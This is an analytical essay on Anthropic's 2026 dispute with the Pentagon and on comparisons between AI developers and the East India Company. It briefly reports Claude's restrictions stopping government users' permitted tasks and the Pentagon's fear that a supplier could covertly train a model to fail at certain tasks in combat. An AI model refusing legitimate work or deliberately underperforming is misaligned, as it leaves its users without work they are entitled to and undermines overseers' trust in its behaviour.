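Several civilian agencies cut off access within hours of Trump's post. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it. The company estimated that the full set of measures would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, far more than its Pentagon agreement was worth. Most of the pressure therefore came from the threat to its other customers, which the government could not have created simply by cancelling a contract.

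### The two arguments

For Hegseth, the dispute was about who controls the armed forces. Voters choose a president, who commands the military within laws that Congress passes. If the Pentagon accepts a limit stricter than the law, a private company has made a rule of war that no elected official approved. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its prohibitions. No commander could plan an operation that depended on such a call.

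The Pentagon also argued that it could not be sure how Claude would behave. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a "constitution", a set of principles the company wrote, and Amodei has said this training gives the model values and a character. Buyers can test a finished model, but they cannot inspect it to learn everything it will refuse to do. A supplier that objected to a war could train the next version to fail at certain tasks, and the military might discover this only in combat. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) defends the Pentagon on this ground, stressing the uncertainty that arises when the supplier of a critical system "reserves control over lawful military uses" of it.

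Amodei accepted that the department, not a company, makes military decisions. He defended the two limits by arguing that Anthropic knew how its models fail. He said Claude was not reliable enough to choose whom to kill, and a mistake could be disastrous. On surveillance, he argued that AI allows forms of monitoring that legislators never considered, so a promise to stay within existing law protects Americans less than it appears to.

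The company also argued that a customer who dislikes a seller's terms can buy elsewhere but should not be able to punish the seller. It had been open about what it would not sell, and had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. If the government could instead label a seller a security threat and scare away its other customers, the company argued, no contractor could safely refuse any term, even one it thought was dangerous.

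Both arguments have a gap. The Pentagon's fear of hidden changes applies to every AI supplier, and its lawyers conceded before Lin that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so they had to rely on distrust of Anthropic in particular. The company's open objections gave the Pentagon some reason to expect resistance, although a company planning sabotage would have had reason to hide them. Anthropic's suggestion that the Pentagon use another supplier understates how much disruption an established supplier can cause, since even the president's order allowed six months to replace Claude.

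### Two laws and two courts

The Pentagon based its designation on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. It filed both cases on 9 March.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| The risk | An "adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national security system | "Any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" information technology |
| What the Pentagon may do | Keep a supplier out of sensitive military and intelligence systems | Bar contracts with a supplier, and subcontracts that use it for the department's work |
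| Main safeguards | Written finding that milder measures are not available; explanation to Congress | The same written finding; notice and a chance to reply, which can come later in an emergency |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful, 25 September 2026, by 2 votes to 1 |

Neither statute lets the Pentagon make a company sell, or bar contractors from doing unrelated business with that company. The government's lawyers admitted that Hegseth's ban on "any commercial activity" had no legal basis, but would not agree to an order against it.

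Lin suspended all the measures on 26 March and ruled against them in August. She held that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, which the First Amendment protects, and had punished it without giving it a chance to respond. She read section 3252 as applying to covert sabotage, not to a company arguing openly about a contract.

The procedure was also defective. Hegseth had to explain to Congress why milder measures would not work, but he sent six identical letters that did not discuss any. The Pentagon's rules called for a risk assessment by its intelligence under secretary, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was still negotiating with the company. The government's reasons also changed during the case. On 17 March Michael declared that Anthropic might shut Claude off in the middle of an operation. A week later, after the company showed that it had no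 such access, he wrote only about the danger of tampered updates.

Courts usually give the government extra room to restrict the speech of its employees and contractors. Lin refused to apply that standard because she found that the government had used its sovereign power rather than its power as a customer. But she rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded the president's constitutional authority, and she left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude by ordinary means.

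The D.C. Circuit was more favorable to the government. On 8 April it refused to suspend the designation under section 4713 while it heard the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interference with military purchasing during a war. In September Judge Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the exclusion. He found that the Pentagon had ample grounds to doubt Claude's reliability, had notified Anthropic promptly enough, and had acted because the company refused an essential contract term. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

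The statutes' different wording explains part of the disagreement. A company that trains its model to refuse tasks fits the description of "any person" who might "manipulate" a system more easily than that of an "adversary" who might "subvert" it. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling even though Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

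But the judges also interpreted the same events differently. Katsas wrote that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped government users from completing tasks. Lin examined an incident of this kind at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial model, and found that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. Katsas also cited a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation overseas. In Lin's account, an Anthropic executive had asked another contractor about that use, nobody had tried to stop it, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object.

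Some evidence supports each court's view of the government's motive. Hegseth's post supports Lin's view because it attacked the company's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". His earlier offer to drop the matter if Anthropic accepted one clause supports Katsas's.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), it warned of "virtually unchecked power" over every contractor. The court had not decided by 20 November. That day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted that it would grant the request because it had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. For now the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and contractors' work for it, but Lin's ruling bars it from punishing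 those contractors for using Claude elsewhere.

### Capabilities the company had first

While its lawyers were fighting the designation, Anthropic had a new model that the government wanted, Claude Mythos Preview. On 7 April 2026 it announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to the model so they could find and repair flaws in their software. Anthropic kept the model from the general public because of its skill at hacking. Epoch AI, a research group, concluded in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that the model's ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, though its advantage in finding them was less clear.

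Anthropic decided who would get Mythos. It briefed senior officials before any outsider could use the model, and later gave government partners access. On 17 April Amodei and White House officials discussed possible collaboration, and according to news reports around that time, the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA were starting to use Mythos. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which was still excluding Anthropic under section 4713. Lin took this cooperation as a sign that officials did not really fear sabotage, but they may instead have wanted Mythos enough to accept the risk.

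In June the government placed temporary export controls on Anthropic's models. Export controls forbid a company to supply a technology abroad without a licence. The state can impose them even on a company from which it buys nothing, and they affect business unrelated to government purchasing. They cannot force a company to sell to the Pentagon or change a contract.

Later in the year the government again had to learn about a new capability from the companies that had it. On 5 December Anthropic and its rival OpenAI published their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. While testing unreleased models, the companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said they had told the US government first. They named no algorithms, withheld their methods and saw no immediate threat to the public.

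Other evidence supports their account of the order of events. On 2 December, three days before the announcement, the NSA urged the most sensitive US networks to speed up their move to newer encryption. The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) that Britain's cybersecurity agency had heard about the weaknesses from the Americans and confirmed that they were real. So the companies informed the state before the public, but they had the knowledge first and could choose when to share it.

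### A "morally binding" promise

On 29 September 2026, four days after the D.C. Circuit ruled against his company, Amodei signed an agreement with Trump at the White House. The leaders of Google, Meta and Nvidia also signed it, as did OpenAI's president and Elon Musk for xAI. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* gives the agreement's title as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

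The agreement has four points, all voluntary. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each company promised to set up "robust internal controls" and to work with an independent outside auditor to check them. A committee of the company's board would then evaluate its internal and external auditors' reports. The signatories added that it might make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

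Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and, according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*, "almost like a constitution". Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* notes that it is not legally enforceable. Trump said that a committee of about ten people would watch over the project and that he would consult the industry and name an overseer. Without a law to enforce, the overseer could ask a company to keep its word, or complain publicly if it did not, but could not punish it.

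Parliament could demand concessions from the East India Company because the company risked losing its chartered privileges. The 2026 agreement gives the AI companies no powers or exclusive rights, so the government has no such privileges to withhold from a signatory that breaks its promises.

It also leaves the state less informed than the Regulating Act of 1773 did, because the AI companies' auditors report to the companies' boards.

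### Who could make whom do what

The Pentagon never got Anthropic to permit the two uses. It could stop buying Claude and make its contractors do the same in their work for the department. The ban on all business with Anthropic would have hurt the company far more, but the government's own lawyers could not defend that ban.

Forcing Anthropic to cooperate might not have helped much. If Hegseth had used the Defense Production Act to make the company retrain Claude, the people he distrusted would still have done the training.

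Anthropic could refuse certain uses of its own model, but it could not keep the military from using AI for those purposes while competitors were willing to sell. Within hours of the break, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. OpenAI said the deal included safeguards, which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff.

Anthropic had more influence where it had no close competitor. Officials who had just tried to drive it out of government came to discuss Mythos within weeks. This influence may not last long. Epoch AI estimated Mythos's lead at months, and in the cryptography case two companies made similar discoveries at about the same time.

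Anthropic depended on judges to protect its business, and the most important decision is still open. If the September ruling stands, the Pentagon can exclude a supplier that has hidden nothing, provided the Pentagon has some reason to doubt how the product will behave. Even if the full court overturns the ruling, the Pentagon can still decline to buy Claude.

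## Who compares AI developers to the East India Company, and what they argue

Writers were comparing AI companies with the East India Company by late 2023, when Zócalo Public Square's *Why Won’t Governments Regulate AI?* asked what happens when even nations have to answer to a corporation. The comparison is now common, but people use it to argue for different things. Some say private firms are gradually taking over the work of government, and others say weaker countries are coming to depend on foreign technology. The historian William Dalrymple uses it more hopefully, to argue that states can still bring such firms under control. Each argument relies on a different part of the company's history, so a historical error in one may not weaken the others.

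### Gradual takeover

The political scientist Allison Stanger published "The AI Raj" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 2025. ("Raj" is the usual name for British rule in India.) The long extracts in (Roughly) Daily's *I believe there are more instances of the abridgement of freedom* and The Jackpot's *The AI Raj* contain this argument:

1. In 1600 the EIC received narrow powers. It could set up trading posts, negotiate with local rulers and defend its trade.
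2. Its commercial success gradually justified further powers. It could mint coins by 1677 and was collecting Bengal's taxes by 1765.
3. This happened so slowly that "few contemporaries even noticed".
4. AI firms promise governments efficiency, and each gain becomes a reason to hand over more authority.
5. Firms can change software overnight, while a congressional inquiry takes months or years, so legislators will always be responding to an earlier problem.
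6. Unless democracies act immediately, they risk permanent subordination to people nobody elected.

Her main example of the fourth step is Elon Musk's "Department of Government Efficiency". Its staff got access to federal payment systems to look for waste, and within weeks they could reportedly alter government databases. But this was a government body acting on the president's authority, so it is better evidence that a president can give a businessman power than that AI firms acquire power by default.

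Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us*, adds that users cannot easily leave. The same firm trains the model, owns the infrastructure and rewrites the rules, and a customer cannot take months of accumulated conversations to a competitor. She proposes small AI systems governed by libraries and other civic bodies. Each system would shut down unless its local board voted to renew it. Parliament had a similar power over the EIC, whose trading rights came up for renewal every twenty years.

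Elizabeth's charter gave the company less power than Stanger says, since it had no clause on diplomacy or defence. The company gained the power to raise soldiers and make war or peace in 1661, as Inkstick Media's *The Company and the State* notes. This correction helps her argument, because the company started with even less. However, kings granted most of the early powers openly, often to solve a practical problem such as mutiny at sea. Bengal also fits her account badly, because the company went from Plassey to the diwani in only eight years, by fighting.

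She is wrong that few people noticed. A lawyer warned an English court in the 1680s that the company was becoming a kind of republic, and the Commons opened an inquiry fifteen months after the company gained the diwani. Talking Points Memo, which likens today's tech billionaires to the nabobs, notes that lurid accounts of the company's rule circulated widely in Britain.

Stanger's advice to act early still holds after these corrections, but for a different reason. British politicians saw the problem by 1766 but took another 92 years to end Company rule, partly because the state wanted a share of the money. The EIC's history doesn't support her warning of permanent subordination, since the Company eventually lost all its powers.

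### Dependence on foreign providers

*The Invisible Charter*, a 2026 paper from ICML, a major machine-learning conference, argues that frontier AI developers are repeating the East India Company's move from trade to government, only much faster. It says they supply systems to foreign countries that cannot audit, copy or refuse them. According to the paper, a country's technical reliance then gives the supplier power to set norms, so the supplier's rules become the country's rules. The country loses what the paper calls cognitive sovereignty, roughly its control over the systems its people use to think and decide.

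There is good evidence that even rich countries rely on foreign technology for AI. Benaich (2025), in *‘Sovereign AI’ is political branding*, points out that the United Arab Emirates is spending $20 billion on a "sovereign" AI project that runs entirely on American chips, software and infrastructure. Benaich is a technology investor, but this dependence is easy to check.

Popular versions of the comparison are blunter. *From East India Company to Big Tech* (2025), a cover story in the Indian magazine The Week, describes a world divided into digital colonies of the United States and China. On a Goalhanger podcast, the journalist Karen Hao discusses the similarities between OpenAI and the EIC, and the AI industry's use of workers in insecure jobs in poorer countries.

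The trade history does not fit the second premise. Before Plassey, the company needed Bengal's cloth and had to pay for it mainly in silver, while Bengal did not rely on anything the company sold.

Indian rulers did become dependent on the company's soldiers, which is a better precedent for the paper's argument than the one it uses. In 1765 the nawab of Bengal gave up most of his army and so relied on a foreign firm for an essential service. When the company cut his allowance, he no longer had the means to bargain with it.

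The same history supports one of the paper's remedies, which is to guarantee customers a way to leave a supplier. In the 1750s, an Indian ruler who disliked the EIC's terms could hire French troops instead, but this became much harder after the French surrendered Pondicherry in 1761. The precedent is less applicable to what a supplier can do to a customer who stays. The company had troops inside Bengal and could replace Bengal's ruler, while an AI developer can only withdraw or alter its product.

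Common Dreams' *Oligarchical AI Neocolonialism* (2026) starts from Lancashire's cotton mills and warns that countries could become permanent tenants, paying rent on their own minerals, water and data. The Lancashire precedent is more about governments than companies, because Parliament pressed India to give up its import duties after the EIC had gone. For AI, it suggests that a dependent country should worry at least as much about the US government as about OpenAI.

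### States can master corporations

Dalrymple, who has written four books on the EIC, made his argument in the New York Times on 28 August 2026. According to Common Dreams, he argues that the government took the company's army and territory after the rebellion of 1857, even though the company had great influence in Parliament and an army twice the size of Britain's. He adds that today's technology firms have no armies, and that governments still have the legal instruments to break them up but lack the "political nerve".

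Some of his figures for MPs are wrong, but his argument depends only on the company having many friends in the Commons. His choice of 1858 is a bigger problem, because by then ministers had controlled the company's policy in India for more than seventy years. Talking Points Memo more accurately describes the company as being regulated and nationalised in stages over three-quarters of a century.

The Regulating Act of 1773 supports his argument better, because Parliament imposed terms while the company still had its army and its monopoly. But Parliament could do this because the company urgently needed a loan, so nerve alone does not explain the Act.

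Dalrymple also notes that in June 2025 the US Army made senior executives of Palantir, Meta and OpenAI lieutenant colonels in its Reserve. He thinks this puts the executives ahead of their eighteenth-century counterparts in one way, but Robert Clive held the same rank from the Crown in 1755 while he was an East India Company official.

Gautam Mukunda, a Bloomberg columnist, is less reassured by the Company's end. He wants limits now because Indians had suffered a century of Company rule by the time Britain ended it. His column in The Star, *AI is power-hungry in that other way, too*, describes executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind sitting with heads of government at the 2026 G7 summit. He argues that although everyone can become richer, any power the executives gain is taken from elected leaders.

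Mukunda calls the EIC the first company-state, answerable only to its shareholders, with an army of 260,000. The VOC has a better claim to be first, since its 1602 charter already allowed it to have forts and soldiers. The EIC's army reached its peak of 260,000 only after 1824, when the company was least independent and its directors answered to ministers as well as shareholders. Mukunda's point about the harm of delay is sound and doesn't depend on these details.

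### More guarded comparisons

In *Silicon Sovereigns*, Chesterman (2025), a law professor in Singapore, uses the East India Company to illustrate a shift of power from governments to companies. His best evidence concerns AI research. Industry released all but three of the dozens of significant AI models that Stanford's AI Index tracked in 2022. About 70 per cent of new AI PhDs now go into industry, up from about 20 per cent two decades ago.

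He likens the technology giants' power to that of the EIC in the early 1800s, when he says the company had an army and controlled half of the world's trade. The trade figure is almost certainly wrong. In ProMarket, Swati Srivastava puts the English share of Asian trade at a quarter in 1650, a third in 1780 and two-thirds in 1820. By 1820 other British merchants were also trading with India. But even if the company had carried the full two-thirds, it would have controlled half of world trade only if Asian trade made up three-quarters of the total, leaving a quarter for all trade within Europe and across the Atlantic.

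Lower estimates of the East India Company's size don't weaken Chesterman's argument, because he concedes that today's firms may lack its economic and military power, and a smaller company would narrow that gap. He adds that the firms' cultural and political influence is "arguably greater", which may be true, but he offers no way to measure it.

Marcuzzi and Terzi (2026), in *Outsourcing the final frontier*, make a quantitative comparison, but for rockets rather than AI. They compare SpaceX's share of the mass launched into orbit worldwide with each East India company's share of the shipping tonnage that went round the Cape of Good Hope. SpaceX's share rose from under 10 per cent in 2014 to nearly 80 per cent in 2025.

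They also explain how SpaceX's dominance builds. Reusable rockets pay off only if a firm launches often, so SpaceX created its own demand with Starlink, its satellite internet service, which accounted for 72 per cent of its launches in 2025. Frequent launches lower costs, and the firm learns things from them that its competitors cannot. The US government then depends on SpaceX and hesitates to restrain it for fear of falling behind China. When President Trump threatened SpaceX's contracts, Musk threatened to retire the capsule that takes American astronauts to the International Space Station.

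Marcuzzi and Terzi say the EIC's 1600 charter let it govern territory and wage war, but the company gained those powers some sixty years later. They also say European states left their companies largely unregulated to avoid losing ground to competitors. Britain's record is more mixed, because Parliament regulated the EIC in 1773 and 1784, while France was still a dangerous enemy. Their main claim, that reform tends to come only after a crisis, fits the reforms of 1773 and 1858 well.

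They admit that space has no inhabitants to conquer or tax, but argue that this does not change how a firm gains power over its own government. They suggest that AI firms may gain power in the same way. That would depend on how concentrated the AI industry becomes. In 2026 the Pentagon had more than one supplier to choose from, and it reached a deal with OpenAI within hours of breaking with Anthropic.

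Joshua Ehrlich, a historian of the EIC, makes a narrower comparison. In *CASI Deep Dive*, he and Venkat discuss how both the company and today's technology firms have presented themselves as servants of knowledge while moving into science and education. This comparison is about how companies justify themselves, so it doesn't depend on military power or trade figures.

### Reasoning from famous companies

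Most of these writers chose the EIC because it ended up ruling an empire, which makes it a poor guide to what usually happens. None of them reports how many companies were given similar powers, or how many of those came to rule territory. Suppose, using invented numbers, that fifty companies received a monopoly and permission to arm themselves, and two came to rule provinces. Someone who studied only those two would find a monopoly and guns in both cases, and could easily conclude that such companies tend to become governments, although the other 48 did not.

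These comparisons would give a different impression if they covered more of the chartered companies. Denmark founded East India companies in 1616, 1670 and 1732, and none of them built anything like British India. Marcuzzi and Terzi include the Danish companies in their shipping data, but group them with the Swedish and Ostend companies as "other" and draw most of their lessons from the British, Dutch and French companies. The Hudson's Bay Company had almost the same legal powers as the EIC for two centuries and fought no wars of conquest. The EIC itself was mainly a trading company for its first 150 years.

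Writers have ordinary reasons for leaving these companies out. Few readers have heard of the Ostend company, and historians have less to explain about a firm that stayed small. Some of the failures are also poor comparisons, because kings interfered with them so much that they never had a fair chance. But a writer who excludes them for that reason also needs to check whether the successful companies had unusual advantages.

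The well-known cases are also not fully independent, so they provide less evidence than the same number of companies that developed separately. The Crown copied the Hudson's Bay Company's war clause from the EIC's, and kings in France and Denmark were imitating the Dutch and English.

Other works on AI use different precedents, which raises the question of why a chartered company is the right one. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) uses countries' struggles for control of their oil. Verity Harding, a former head of policy at Google DeepMind, chose the space race, in vitro fertilisation and the internet for her book *AI Needs You*, and concluded that democracies can shape a new technology. Chesterman calls her decision to start at the Second World War "somewhat arbitrary", an objection that also applies to starting in 1600, when the East India Company received its charter.

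The best reply is that a precedent can show that something is possible without showing that it is likely. One example is enough to refute the claim that a business could never end up governing millions of people. The EIC's records are also detailed enough to trace the steps by which this happened, such as the nawab giving up his soldiers, and readers can look for the same steps elsewhere. This defence works only if the conditions that made those steps possible still exist, and each condition has to be checked separately.

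A single company's history supports some of these arguments better than others. Dalrymple claims only that states can master corporations, and one good example is enough to show that. *The Invisible Charter* and Stanger's essays describe a path that AI firms are already on, and one company's history is weak evidence for that claim.

If a disaster would be bad enough, its possibility can justify a cheap precaution, such as keeping a second supplier. Stanger puts the first stage of her library network at $1 billion to $1.5 billion over three years, and the full federal version at $50 billion to $75 billion over five years. Before spending the larger sum, a government would reasonably want an estimate of how likely the takeover is, which the EIC example alone can't provide.

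## Where the comparison with AI developers holds and where it fails

The East India Company (EIC) is an unusual precedent, and the table compares it with four others. The figures for the population and naval strength of the Dutch East India Company (VOC) come from Phillips and Sharman.

| Company | Source of power | Use of force | People ruled | How its rule ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | Dutch charter, contracts with island rulers, conquest | Conquered the Banda Islands; strongest navy between East Africa and the Americas in the 1600s | By the late 1700s, more people than lived in the Netherlands | Bankruptcy, then state takeover, 1796-99 |
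| EIC | English charters, then the Mughal grant of the diwani | Conquered much of India | About a fifth of the world's population at its height | Parliament took its powers in stages, 1773-1858 |
| HBC | English charter | Fought French and Montreal rivals; no wars of conquest | Its own posts and about 12,000 people at Red River | Sold its claim to Canada, 1869-70 |
| Royal Niger | British charter and 396 treaties | Fought Nembe, Bida and Ilorin | Communities along the lower Niger | Government bought it out, 1900 |
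| British South Africa | Mining concession and British charter | Conquered the Ndebele; raided the Transvaal | Southern and Northern Rhodesia | Settlers chose self-government; Britain took over, 1923-24 |

All five companies had a written grant from a European government, and all ruled people who had no vote in the country that issued it. None of the companies fought that government to keep their powers. Even the EIC lost India through an Act of Parliament, despite having troops. It could not use them in Britain, where its directors, shareholders and creditors lived.

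The companies differed more in how they made money than in their legal powers. This helps explain why the East India Company became a conqueror and the Hudson's Bay Company, with nearly the same powers, did not. We therefore can't predict much about a company's behavior from its charter alone, without checking its other features.

### No charter, and no expiry date

No government has authorised an AI developer to make war, judge crimes or collect taxes. Anthropic was formed by filing papers in Delaware, as any American business can be. The cover of its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its first public sale of shares, gives the company's name "as specified in its charter", but Anthropic wrote that charter itself.

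Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated public purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose members have no financial stake generally elects a majority of the board. The founders will have 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other questions that go to stockholders. The commentator Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely, since they and the employees together can overrule the trust.

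In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, Lévesque (2026) compares Anthropic's structure with those of Google and OpenAI and argues that all three settle conflicts in favour of financial interest, whatever their missions. A company that writes its own mission can also revise its structure. OpenAI, for example, began as a nonprofit, became a capped-profit company and is now a public benefit corporation like Anthropic.

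AI developers have no charter, which counts heavily against the comparison. Seventeenth-century charters barred rivals from a trade and gave a company's judges and soldiers legal authority. OpenAI has no such authority, so its employees would be committing a crime if they locked up a customer.

However, a charter could expire. In 1813 and 1833 ministers set conditions for the EIC because its exclusive rights were running out. No similar deadline forces Congress to reconsider what Google may do with AI. The HBC's critics faced the same difficulty, because its charter was permanent.

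Congress is in a better position than those critics in one respect, because it has made no grant to AI developers that it would have to buy back. It can pass a law covering all of them whenever it has the votes, as Parliament could in 1858. But Congress has no deadline, and legislators without one often put off difficult votes.

### Soldiers and software

The EIC took Bengal by force and then collected its taxes. AI developers have no soldiers, and a few federal marshals with a court order could close Anthropic's head office.

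But software is becoming part of military power. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, writes that Claude was supporting US military operations in Iran when the Pentagon designated its developer, Anthropic, a supply chain risk. He adds that a company that achieved superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in every field, could launch cyberattacks or create new weapons.

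Supplying an army is very different from commanding one. East India Company officers decided where their troops went, whereas Anthropic had no control over Claude once it was running on Pentagon systems. A model skilled at hacking, such as Mythos, is closer to a private weapon, because the company has it before any government does. But using it to attack someone's computers would be illegal for Anthropic too.

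AI developers have no private armies, which should reassure foreign countries more than it reassures Americans. The EIC used its soldiers against Indian rulers and European competitors, never against Parliament. Its influence at home came from money, information and the government's reliance on it, all of which a company can have without an army.

### Customers who can leave

Anthropic's customers are much freer to leave than the villagers of Bengal, who had to pay taxes to the EIC. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that Anthropic had revenue of $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026. About four-fifths came from businesses that pay by usage, and many can cut their use or end their contracts with little or no notice.

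Some writers see something like territory in the digital world. Segal quotes the political analyst Ian Bremmer, who says technology companies "exercise a form of sovereignty" over digital space. A business that has built its work around one AI model may find it expensive to switch. But Anthropic has been offering business customers lower prices if they sign contracts for several years with a minimum spend, whereas a government can compel people to pay taxes without offering discounts.

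This is one of the comparison's weakest points. The comparison would be stronger if people needed a particular company's AI to get work, public services or medical care, because most could not then give it up.

### Rivals a few months behind

The EIC had a legal monopoly on English trade with India for most of two centuries. AI developers have no such protection, and some of their competitors give away open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public. Anyone can download these models and run them on their own computers, and the developer cannot take back the copies.

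*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days open-weight models trail closed ones. It takes an open-weight model's score on a combined index of tests and finds when a publicly available closed model first matched it. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. An American agency that relies on open-weight models but refuses to use Chinese ones would therefore be about six months behind rather than three.

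Other measures give broadly similar results. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) cites an average gap of about four months between closed and open models, and reports that on 1 September the four highest-scoring models on one index were closed and the next four were open. The gap is wider for hacking and computer defence, at six to seven months, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

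Open models are already good enough to compete for much of the developers' business. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) finds that two Chinese open models can do many of the coding and agent tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue. It also notes fears that cheap substitutes could destroy the leading companies' profit margins.

These comparisons cover only models the public can use. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private, so the real lead could be longer. Governments could also remove some of the competition. According to Mozilla, the US government debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

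A merger between AI developers could also weaken competition, as the HBC's 1821 merger did in the fur trade. AI developers cannot currently dictate terms to their customers, but this difference from the EIC could disappear faster than any other.

### Offices, data centres and unpaid bills

The chartered companies owed much of their freedom to their distance from the governments that chartered them. American AI developers have their offices within easy reach of officials, and in February 2026 several agencies stopped using Claude within hours of a post by the president.

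The computers used for AI are also within the US government's reach. Segal reports that in May 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's GPU cluster performance, a measure of the computing power available for AI, and China had 15 per cent. A company cannot move a large data centre out of the country as it could a ship. The US government's advantage could shrink, since the Gulf states and others hope to host more of the industry, but it is far greater than any George III had in Bengal.

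Supervisors who are close by can still act too slowly, which is Stanger's worry about Congress. But an American official who objects to what an AI developer is doing can at least stop its next step, whereas news from India often reached London too late for officials there to do the same.

Anthropic also rents most of the computing power it needs. Kahn reports that it has committed to buy at least $475 billion of cloud computing, about four-fifths of it from Amazon, Alphabet, SpaceXAI and Microsoft. With leases on chips, the total could reach $750 billion. Amazon, Alphabet and SpaceXAI also train models that compete with Claude.

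A government that wanted to stop Anthropic could put pressure on its few large suppliers as well as on the company itself. The East India Company was less exposed to such pressure because it had its own forts and soldiers. This check is also weaker for some frontier AI developers, such as Google, whose parent company owns data centres.

Anthropic could face the kind of financial pressure that made the EIC accept new rules in 1773, because it must pay for much of the computing it has committed to buy whether or not its customers need it. By June 2026 it had contracts for only about $10.8 billion of future sales. But it is far from desperate, since Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion, more than a quarter of its cloud commitments.

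Large debts can protect a company too. If Anthropic could not pay its suppliers, they would lose some of their best business and have good reason to ask Washington for help. Unlike Parliament in 1773, a modern government might help without attaching conditions, especially if it feared losing an important supplier to a foreign buyer or bankruptcy.

### Buying influence

Britain's nabobs entered the Commons themselves. AI developers have mostly tried to influence who gets elected.

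*The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), by Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for stricter election-spending rules, puts the industry's contributions before the 2026 midterms at more than $180 million. The total covers money that developers and a few rich individuals gave to super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections, and to groups that do not disclose their donors.

Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that the two largest AI super PAC networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million supporting or opposing Alex Bores. Bores had written an AI regulation bill in New York's state legislature and was running for Congress. He lost, though one defeat cannot show what the money achieved. Other legislators will still have noticed that writing such a bill could draw heavy spending against them.

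The money also attracted attention that the donors may not have wanted. Bores said that it "really served to elevate the issue of AI". *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge's (2026) investigation for The Intercept, describes a backlash in both parties that led the super PACs to change their tactics. Only 5 per cent of their direct spending went to close general election races.

East India money had the most influence on matters that few voters followed, such as the debts of the nawab of the Carnatic. If the same is true of AI, the industry is more likely to influence an obscure clause in a spending bill than the outcome of a high-profile election. This part of the comparison holds up well, though it applies equally to oil and drug companies.

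### A government that needs the product

A government that depends on a company may be reluctant to discipline it. In 1767 Britain left the EIC in charge of Bengal in return for a share of the money. The American government has a similar reason to be lenient with AI developers, because it has no equivalent product of its own. Segal compares about $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research in 2025 with more than $109 billion of private American investment in 2024.

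Those figures leave out military research and come from different years, but that does not explain so large a difference. Phillips and Sharman argue that states dropped their companies partly because the states had learned to do the work themselves. If they are right, the US government is not ready to replace the AI developers, because it has not learned to build comparable models.

A government that needs what a company provides can also take control of it. Britain wanted Bengal's revenue, and Parliament supervised the EIC more closely as that revenue grew more important. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) argues that governments and AI companies can each strengthen or weaken the other, rather than always competing for a fixed amount of power. The bargain of 1767 strengthened both the British government and the EIC.

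That bargain did nothing for the people who paid the taxes. A close partnership between Washington and a few AI developers could likewise benefit both sides while leaving outsiders with less protection. This danger is easy to miss if the only worry is that companies will overpower governments.

### What outsiders can find out

British ministers waited months for news from India, and much of it came through the company they were supposed to supervise. News travels faster now, but Segal argues that the leading AI laboratories understand their technology better than regulators do, and that this could leave governments unprepared for a sudden advance.

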